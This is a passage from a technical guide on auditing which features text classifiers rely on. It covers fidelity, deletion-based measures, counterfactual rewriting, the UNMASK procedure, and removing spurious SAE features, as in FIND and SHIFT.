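Such uneven variation is common inside language models, where a few activation coordinates can have extreme values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes trained on full activations, on activations without the direction in which they vary most, and on that direction alone. An auditor could use the same comparison to check how much of the missing score comes from that direction.

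When the listed and missing parts are correlated, their variances do not add up to the total. If they have variances of 4 and 3 and a covariance of −3, the whole score has a variance of 4 + 3 − 6 = 1. The share reproduced is 1 − 3/1 = −2, so the list does worse than a constant. This can happen when the list omits a suppressor. Refitting the weights of the listed features would raise the figure, but only because those features would then stand in for the missing ones. An auditor should therefore say whether the weights are the classifier's own or refitted.

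With SAE features, the missing part also includes the reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured this error for published SAEs with about 16,000 features each. On its task prompts, the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 6 per cent at layer 0 to 53 per cent at layer 22. If the classifier has further layers after the SAE, an auditor cannot simply add up the features' contributions. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) keeps the k largest feature values in each text, rebuilds the activation from them and runs the rest of the model. An auditor would keep the listed features instead.

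A fidelity figure also needs to be compared with the figure for an arbitrary list. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes that used only five features were 87.4 per cent accurate with a fully trained SAE and 79.8 per cent accurate with an SAE whose encoder kept its random starting values. Most of the performance above chance may therefore not depend on learning the right features.

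Even perfect fidelity does not show that the named features are the right ones. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a proof for a simple linear autoencoder. Suppose one dictionary has separate features z₁ for politeness and z₂ for formality, and another has (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The two dictionaries reconstruct every activation identically, and a classifier that uses both features can compute the same score from either dictionary. But a list of only one feature could have high fidelity with one dictionary and low fidelity with the other.

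### Deleting the listed features, then keeping only those

Fidelity describes ordinary texts, in which a listed feature may only accompany the one that matters. Changing the texts separates the two. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that highlight words, defined two measures that also work for lists. With p as the classifier's probability for its original verdict, they are

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the listed words)

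sufficiency = p(full text) − p(listed words only)

If the list carries the decision, deleting its words lowers the probability a lot, and keeping only those words lowers it little. The first drop is called comprehensiveness and the second sufficiency, so a good list has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

Four invented texts show why auditors need both measures. Each text has a total score of 4, including the constant, which gives it a probability of 98 per cent.

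| Contribution of listed words | Contribution of other words | Constant | Probability without listed words (%) | Probability with listed words only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −2 | 12 | 98 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 73 | 73 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | −5 | 38 | 38 |
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 98 | 12 |

In the second row, the listed words are enough to produce the verdict, but so are the remaining words. An auditor whose only test was to keep just the listed words would think that they explained the decision, and one whose only test was to delete them would think that they were unnecessary. In the third row, the verdict requires both groups of words.

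Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this kind of redundancy with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Mueller recommends removing features in combination, and adding a feature where it is absent to see whether the behaviour appears. In a linear classifier, the auditor can avoid part of the problem by measuring the score instead of the probability or the verdict. In the second row, deleting the listed words lowers the score by 3 whatever else the text contains. Mueller notes that in large language models, too, each cause often adds a measurable amount, and that nobody has yet shown how common full redundancy is.

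The bigger problem with deletion is that it produces texts unlike any in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, point out that a classifier's response to such texts may depend on accidents such as its random starting values, because it was not trained to handle them. They randomly chose 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words in texts from two datasets, removed them using five different methods, and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they hid the words from the model's attention or replaced them with a mask token. Replacing the same words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did.

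Hase and colleagues then trained classifiers on ordinary texts together with copies that lacked most of their words. These classifiers handled missing words much better and lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on full texts. On a set of yes-or-no questions, deleting the most effective words a random search found lowered an ordinary classifier's probability by 55.8 points, but lowered it by only 31.6 points in a classifier also trained on incomplete texts. Retraining a classifier already in service would change the classifier being audited. An auditor can instead delete the same number of other words of similar frequency and compare the effects.

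The auditor should also fix the list before running the test, because anyone who searches for words that score well on these measures will find some. Random search, which tried up to a thousand sets of words for each text and kept the best, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. On several datasets, the classifier was more confident when given only the chosen words than when given the whole text.

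The measures can also rank explanations differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the explanation whose words flip the verdict with the fewest deletions can have the worst sufficiency. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that sufficiency mostly captures the influence of the words left out of the explanation, and has a clear meaning only when comparing explanations.

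### Texts where the feature and the label disagree

An auditor can test whether a classifier relies on a feature by using natural texts that contain the feature but have a different label from the one it predicts. The auditor compares how often the classifier gives that predicted label to these texts and to texts without the feature. For example, a spam filter that relies on the word "free" should wrongly flag many legitimate emails that contain it. This test requires labeled texts but no editing.

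The result can depend heavily on which texts the auditor uses. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) showed this in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* using natural language inference, a task in which a classifier decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Classifiers trained on MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. "The actor paid the doctor" does follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but two sentences can share every word without one following from the other.

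Joshi and colleagues tested classifiers on two sets of pairs with high overlap but no entailment. The language model RoBERTa-large was right on 56.2 per cent of the pairs from HANS, which was written to expose reliance on overlap, and 93.6 per cent of those from MNLI itself. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and sentences with "probably", so some of the model's errors on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

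They also distinguish features that are irrelevant to the correct label from features that are necessary but not sufficient. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a film review is positive, so changing it should not affect the prediction. The word "not" often decides whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, so a good classifier must respond to it. A faulty classifier predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Deleting "not" can't expose this fault, because a correct classifier would also change its prediction.

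### Editing one feature and keeping the label

Counterfactual edits remove a feature from a text while leaving its correct label unchanged. The rewriting test by Dugan and colleagues is similar. An edit's effect on a single text is the classifier's output after the edit minus its output before. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls the average effect over many texts the causal concept effect.

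They warn that a human edit only approximates this effect, since nobody knows exactly how the text would have read if the feature had been different from the start. They avoid the problem by generating texts from an explicit causal model. For a set of CVs, a program can change an applicant's race, update everything in the model that depends on it, and have a language model write the CV again from the same template and persona. This gives a reference for judging other methods but does not help with texts that already exist.

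Language models also make changes nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this in *RATE* using reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews so that they didn't begin with a vowel. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, so the rise can't be attributed to the change of first letter alone.

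Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. If x₀ is the text rewritten without the feature, and x₁ is x₀ rewritten to put the feature back, the effect is

s(x₁) − s(x₀)

instead of s(x) − s(x₀). In the example, x₁ began with a vowel again but kept the corrected spelling. It scored −5.6, the same as x₀, so the effect was zero. In a test on a sentiment classifier, double rewriting put the effect of length near zero however strongly length and positive sentiment were correlated in the texts. The estimate from a single rewrite drifted further below zero as the correlation grew. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same sorts of unwanted changes in both directions, and that these changes affect the score independently of the feature.

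### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine several of these tests in an automated procedure. It looks for surface patterns that predict a label, checks them statistically and then tests whether a trained classifier relies on them. They applied it to the smaller "base" versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model of the same design. A full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language model fees, most of it for writing the edits.

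GPT-4o first reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that is true or false for any text. This avoids the problem of misleading names, because anyone can run the code and see exactly where the feature is present. On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against examples. After corrections and the removal of duplicates, 172 features remained.

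Next, the program calculates the odds ratio for each feature and label, which is the odds of the label among examples with the feature divided by the odds among examples without it. If 83 per cent of the examples with a feature are contradictions, the odds of a contradiction are 83 to 17, or about 4.9. If the odds without the feature are 0.49, the odds ratio is about 10. A feature needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant association with the label, after a correction for the number of tests. It must then pass again on the 30 per cent of examples set aside for this purpose. The program removes features that are too common or too weakly predictive, and keeps the ten with the highest scores, which combine odds ratio, coverage and precision.

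The program then checks examples where the feature is present but the label doesn't match it. All ten MNLI features passed this screening on both models. Four of them later failed the editing test on RoBERTa, so the screening was not strict enough to identify the features a model relies on.

For the editing test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the feature without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being shown the correct label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For example, one premise about temples in Nepal used "all" twice, and its hypothesis contradicted it with "neither" and "no one knows". The edited version drops both uses of "all" and says that temples "cannot" use a style that is "unknown", so it is still a contradiction.

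Finally, the program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after each edit. It counts a feature as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test is significant at the 1 per cent level. The table gives the results for three training runs of each model. The feature descriptions follow the code, which can define a feature more broadly than its published name suggests. For example, the premise feature called "existential" is true of any premise that contains "was".

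| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter text | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
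| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one text | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
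| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both texts, negative ones in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six, though both were trained on the same data. An audit of the training data alone would have given the same list for both models. For the three features that only BERT used, RoBERTa's probability changed by less than 3 points in every run.

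The feature with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it, but the evidence for this is weak. The feature had only 27 edited pairs, and removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, almost as much as removing negation did. In the run they report in detail, its effect was slightly larger than negation's relative to the variation between pairs (0.32 standard deviations against 0.28). Negation passed because it had 421 pairs. They calculate that with 27 pairs, the test had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. About 120 pairs would have given it an 80 per cent chance at the level of significance they required. The result shows that a high odds ratio doesn't prove that a model uses a feature, but it doesn't show that this feature is harmless.

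### Toxic comments and features edited together

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight identity groups. A common, quicker method ranks single words by how much more often they occur with a label than chance would predict, and its top ten words were all insults. UNMASK's ten features included words for derogatory language, but six others contained the names of identity groups. These six covered Black people, white people, Christians, Muslims, other religions and LGBTQ people, which is every group except men and women. UNMASK found them without using the identity labels.

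When GPT-4o removed all the known features from comments, BERT's probability of toxicity fell by 24 to 67 points, depending on the feature being tested. These figures overstate the effect of single features. If a comment contains both "Muslim" and "stupid", the edit removes both, and the whole drop counts towards each. The MNLI results have the same problem. For instance, the edit to the temple example removed four features.

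In a stricter version for CivilComments, GPT-4o removed one feature and left the others in place. Nine of the ten features passed again on BERT. Interjections failed, although removing them together with other features had lowered the probability by 24 points. Editing one feature at a time has the opposite weakness, because it can make a redundant feature seem unused. An auditor with enough resources should therefore run both tests.

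A single reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were among the 50 MNLI edits, where GPT-4o had, for example, softened "never" to "rarely". Even a few changed labels could distort the results. If a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a good classifier lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points for each of those, the average would fall by 8 points even if the classifier did not rely on the feature. Several effects in the table are no larger than that. But for three features, RoBERTa hardly responded to the same edits, so changed labels probably do not explain BERT's response to those features. UNMASK also compares each original with only one rewrite, so spelling corrections in the rewrite could have affected the results, particularly for informal comments.

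Using the features to retrain the classifiers improved them, which is further evidence that the features matter. Ravuru and Srivastava used the code to sort training examples into balanced groups and tried several retraining methods. The best one for MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent but lowered its accuracy on MNLI itself by about 1 point. On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's last layer raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. An earlier study had reached 70.1 per cent using hand-labelled groups. No method was best on both tasks, and with one of the other methods, the plain list of insults gave a better result than UNMASK's features.

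### Why the test found nothing on sentiment

On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, UNMASK found features such as the presence of "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful", and the features' average odds ratios were about 5. Five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough for an editing test, and BERT appeared to use none of them. Removing them changed the probability by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB.

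Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result, because such words express what the classifier should detect. They also write that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, but that does not follow. The edit had to remove "excellent" and leave the review just as positive, so the new version had to express the same opinion differently. GPT-4o's instructions ruled out simple synonyms, but a phrase like "I could have watched it all night" would satisfy both the code and the check on the label.

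Suppose a word-count classifier gives "excellent" and "unforgettable" a weight of 2 each and ignores everything else. Replacing one word with the other doesn't change the score, even though these two words determine every decision. The swap only tests whether the classifier responds to anything about a word besides its sentiment. It may also have little effect because IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so most contain plenty of other evidence, and the probability may already be too close to 100 per cent to move much.

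Other evidence suggests that sentiment words do matter. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment. The words they removed most often from positive reviews included "great", "good" and "love", and those they inserted included "bad". When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight IMDB features from BERT's activations, accuracy fell from 92 to 72 per cent. The erasure may have removed information about sentiment in general, so it does not prove that BERT uses those particular words, but the drop would be hard to explain if BERT ignored what they express.

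An auditor can test whether the classifier uses "excellent" by replacing it with a neutral word such as "recent", even if this changes the sentiment. The auditor can also make edits that reverse the sentiment, but these need to be varied. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that people often use simple patterns, such as inserting a negation, which leave many of the relevant features unchanged.

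### Features that nobody proposed

An editing test can only cover features that someone has thought of. UNMASK's features must also fit in a line of code, which excludes topic, tone and most matters of style. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search on MNLI with a different language model, gpt-oss-120b, it proposed nine of the ten features that GPT-4o had found. That suggests the proposals are fairly stable, but both models may well miss the same features. On one part of a benchmark for reward models, none of the 95 candidate features predicted which answers people preferred. Ravuru and Srivastava say there may have been no surface pattern to find, or none that their code could express.

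Fidelity is the only one of these measures that reflects features nobody has named, because the variance the list leaves unexplained includes the effects of everything outside it. After the editing tests, an auditor can measure fidelity by using the confirmed features to predict the classifier's scores on new texts. If they explain only 40 per cent of the variance in those scores, the classifier must also be using something else.

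## Deciding which features should not count, and removing them

After an auditor confirms which features a classifier uses, reviewers have to decide which of them should not count. Removing the rejected features tests that decision. If the reviewers chose well, accuracy should rise on texts where those features no longer predict the label. It may fall a little on texts like the training data, where the features still help.

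### Word clouds and a majority vote

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) ran an early version of this test on small convolutional neural networks, then a common kind of text classifier. Each network reduced a text to 30 internal features, and a final layer weighted these to choose a class. For each feature, the researchers made a word cloud of the two- to four-word phrases that had activated it in the training texts, with larger type for stronger activation.

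Ten online workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it fitted, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature's weights supported, the researchers set those weights to zero. They then retrained the final layer on the original data, keeping the disabled features' weights at zero.

A preliminary experiment suggested that people could judge features from their word clouds. The researchers sorted the features of a restaurant-review classifier into three groups of ten by the workers' ratings. Disabling the ten best-rated lowered F1 more than disabling the middle ten, and disabling the ten worst-rated raised it slightly. In a product-review classifier, disabling the worst-rated features lowered F1 slightly, so even these were somewhat useful.

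The clearest success was with the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, where these networks had also learned posters' names. The votes disabled about 14 of the 30 features. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. One would expect this if the workers had removed a cue that worked only in the newsgroups.

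The results on gender were mixed. One classifier decided whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse. To measure its bias, the researchers added up how far each gender's false positive rate was from the overall rate, and did the same for false negatives. After the vote, the total for false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the total for false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

In a classifier of abusive messages, however, workers voted to disable 12 features and the gender bias increased. The instructions told workers not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class. But many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers reasonably judged these phrases abusive, so the features stayed. One person then disabled every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This removed most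 of the bias but also lowered F1 by about 4 per cent on the original dataset. When one feature combines an insult with a gender, a reviewer cannot remove the gender without also removing the insult.

### Removing SAE features by hand

SAE features are often narrower, which should make it easier to decide which ones should not count. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this with a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the training data provided no basis for learning profession rather than gender. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

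The first step was to find the features that mattered. If m is the classifier's error on a text, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, then a feature's effect is the change in m when its activity fᵢ is set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effect from the slope of m:

effect of removing feature i ≈ −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

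They averaged the slope over ten steps between the feature's actual activity and zero. This gave a list of 67 features from different parts of the model.

They then inspected each of the 67 features by hand, looking at the texts that activated it most and the tokens whose probability changed most when they disabled it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women in biographies of women. They set these features to zero inside the model and, as an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

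| Classifier | Correct profession (%) | Output matches gender (%) | Correct profession in worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Removed by hand, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data (oracle) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

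Removing the features raised accuracy by 26.6 points without new labelled texts, and retraining brought it up to the oracle's accuracy. On average, choosing which features to remove by reading worked as well as choosing them with the help of gender labels. Marks and colleagues also tried to review neurons the same way but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

The reviewers had set up the experiment, so they knew that gender was the confound. People looking for an unknown fault would probably do worse. The reviewers also could not review what the SAEs had failed to reconstruct, which was 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with specialised SAEs and raised profession accuracy by a further 1.7 per cent. The additional features explained some of the variance that the general SAEs had missed.

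### Automating the removal

Reading dozens of features for every classifier is slow, so researchers automated SHIFT and turned it into a test of SAEs called spurious correlation removal. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes two replacements for the human reviewer. In the first, a language model judges the features that contribute most to the biased probe. In the second, a program trains another probe to predict the spurious label, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to that probe. The score is

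(accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy)

A score of 1 means removal recovered all the accuracy lost to the spurious cue, and 0 means it recovered none. SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the test in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs. They set features to zero because this removes a concept's influence only if the program has found all the features that represent it. They tried removing between 5 and 500 features and concentrated on 20, a number a person could still review. Of the seven SAE designs they compared, Matryoshka SAEs did best. These contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activations by itself.

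Other scores have been far below 0.86. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) removed 20 features for each of four pairs of professions, and their best score was 0.066. If the gap were as large as in the SHIFT experiment, that score would equal about 2 percentage points of accuracy. They removed features from only one layer, while Marks and colleagues removed more features, from several parts of the model.

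Redundant features may be another reason. One of Gadgil and colleagues' methods pooled the features of eight SAEs trained from different starting values, and it did worse than a single SAE with the same total number of features. They suggest that the pool contained more than 20 similar features for gender, so removing 20 left others in place.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) argues that researchers should stop using the score to evaluate SAEs. Chanin tested one SAE five times with different random seeds. With 500 features removed, the score averaged 0.351, and a difference between two single runs would have to be at least 0.086 to be reliable. The score also fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that recovered those features better tended to score lower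 when the program removed many features.

These objections apply to ranking SAEs by the score. An auditor who has removed features from one particular classifier can measure its accuracy on each group of texts. But a good score would not show that reviewers can find a fault, because the second version of the test uses labels for the spurious cue to select features. An auditor with those labels would already know what to look for.

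### How a removed feature can come back

The test also leaves out retraining. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, for example, keeps the biased probe fixed and changes only the selected features. Developers often retrain a classifier to recover lost accuracy, and it may then learn the same cue from other features.

Suppose that a classifier separates professors from nurses using pronouns, first names and job duties. In the training data, pronouns always indicate the right profession, first names do so 95 per cent of the time and duties 80 per cent of the time. The developer deletes the pronouns and retrains on the same data. If names and duties make their errors independently, the best classifier weights each by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

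Names: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.9

Duties: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.4

When the names and duties in a text suggest different professions, the new classifier goes by the names. It is right on 95 per cent of texts like the training data, so the deletion seems to have barely reduced accuracy on them, but it is right on only half of texts where gender is unrelated to profession. Deleting the names as well would raise the second figure to 80 per cent.

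In the SHIFT experiment, by contrast, retraining on the biased data slightly reduced the match with gender. Marks and colleagues had probably removed so much information about gender that the classifier could learn more from the remaining information about the professions. Retraining can therefore complete a repair or undo it, depending on how thorough the removal was.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Latent Space Explanations for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, change the training itself to discourage such substitutions. A language model reads the ten text snippets that activate each SAE feature most and rates the feature's relevance to the task, following guidelines written by people. In a classifier of harmful requests, it rejected a feature for the word "According" and another for repairs with glue. The method subtracts the rejected features from the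 activations and then trains the classifier to minimise

misfit to the labels + β Σᵢ |w·dᵢ|

where the sum covers the rejected features and β sets the strength of the penalty. The term w·dᵢ is the feature's readout, as defined earlier, so the penalty pushes the classifier's direction away from the directions of the rejected features.

The table gives F1 scores in per cent for three tasks. The ordinary classifier used the same activations without any removal.

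| Task | Ordinary classifier | Features subtracted | Features subtracted and penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 41.0 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Preferred chatbot answers | 69.0 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Disease diagnosis | 65.3 | 65.1 | 66.6 |

Subtracting the features without a penalty did not help on any task. Adding the penalty helped most with harmful requests, where the training and test texts came from different collections. The gain on diagnosis was small compared with the variation between training runs.

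The penalty can miss features that stand in for a rejected one, because it depends on the angle between two features' directions and not on how often the features occur together. Wu and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes gender from medical records but leaves in a history of cervical cancer, which still reveals that the patient is a woman. If the directions for gender and cervical cancer are at right angles, the classifier can use the cervical cancer feature without being penalised. Penalising the correlation between the predictions and the rejected features would solve this problem, but Wu and colleagues decided against it because most SAE features are active so rarely that estimating the correlation would take tens of thousands of texts.

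Whichever method a developer uses, retraining produces new weights, so the old list no longer describes the classifier. The auditor has to make a new list, have people read it, and repeat the fidelity tests and counterfactual edits. The same applies after retraining on rebalanced examples, as Ravuru and Srivastava did with the features from UNMASK. The final test needs texts that nobody used to decide what to remove. Otherwise, after several rounds, the removals may suit mainly that test set.

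### When a predictive cue should not count

Reviewers also need to agree on what makes a feature spurious, and for detectors of AI-written text they may not. Dugan and colleagues write that Kantamneni and colleagues recommended removing all features based on formatting, but the February 2025 version of Kantamneni and colleagues' paper makes no general recommendation about formatting. It calls the final punctuation mark a spurious cue in one dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. It also labels other features as spurious, including one for mathematical or programming notation that separated news topics almost perfectly, apparently because the texts differed in length.

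Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit may be a legitimate cue if it appears consistently in AI-written text across different contexts, and they would let the developer decide case by case. In their peer-review data, for instance, a feature for numbered items in parentheses, such as "(1)", was active in 27,425 reviews by Llama and only 21 by people. This could well be a habit of the model, unlike the final punctuation in the ChatGPT dataset, which was probably an artefact.

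An auditor can test whether the numbered items are typical of AI writing. If they are, they should also be more common in AI-written essays and in reviews by other models, and the difference should remain after a program has converted all the texts to the same format. Dugan and colleagues warn that very specific formatting cues may not carry over to other subjects and models.

A cue can be stable and still be unacceptable. Gender may help to predict who is a nurse in most collections of biographies, but a classifier of professions still should not use it. Marks and colleagues object to unintended cues in general because nobody intended them, even if they predict well. A reviewer who always numbers points in parentheses could also object to a detector that counts this habit as evidence of cheating, even if the cue is usually right. Even when data show that a cue will keep working, people have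 to decide whether it is fair to use.

Reviewers should not assume that a feature is useless just because its name looks irrelevant. In Kantamneni and colleagues' "living room" test, the language model ranked a feature for laboratory equipment least relevant. On the French sentences, however, that feature did slightly better than the one for living rooms (AUC 0.65 against 0.64). Keeping only the features ranked most relevant helped a little on two of their three tasks and failed on the third.

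### What an audit record should state

Such decisions are open to dispute, so an auditor should record enough for someone else to repeat or challenge them:

- How the auditor made the list: the texts and labels on both sides of the comparison, the method and its penalty, and, for SAE features, which SAE the auditor used and who or what named the features.
- The list's fidelity on new texts, compared with that of an arbitrary list of the same length, and whether the weights are the classifier's own or refitted.
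- Who read the list, what they already knew about possible faults, and the exact question they answered. The workers in the FIND experiment on abusive messages chose the class that a word cloud fitted, which is not the same as deciding whether the feature was biased against women.
- Which features the developer removed and why, which disputed features stayed, whether the classifier was retrained, and what the new list contained.
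- Accuracy and error rates for each group of texts, before and after every change.

In the SHIFT experiment, average accuracy was 88.5 per cent whether the 55 features removed were chosen by hand or with gender labels. But accuracy in the worst-performing group was 76.0 per cent after removing the features chosen by hand, and 62.9 per cent after removing those chosen with labels. The record should therefore give the accuracy for each group. It should also give the number of texts in each group, because a measured accuracy of 76 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points if the group has only 100 texts.
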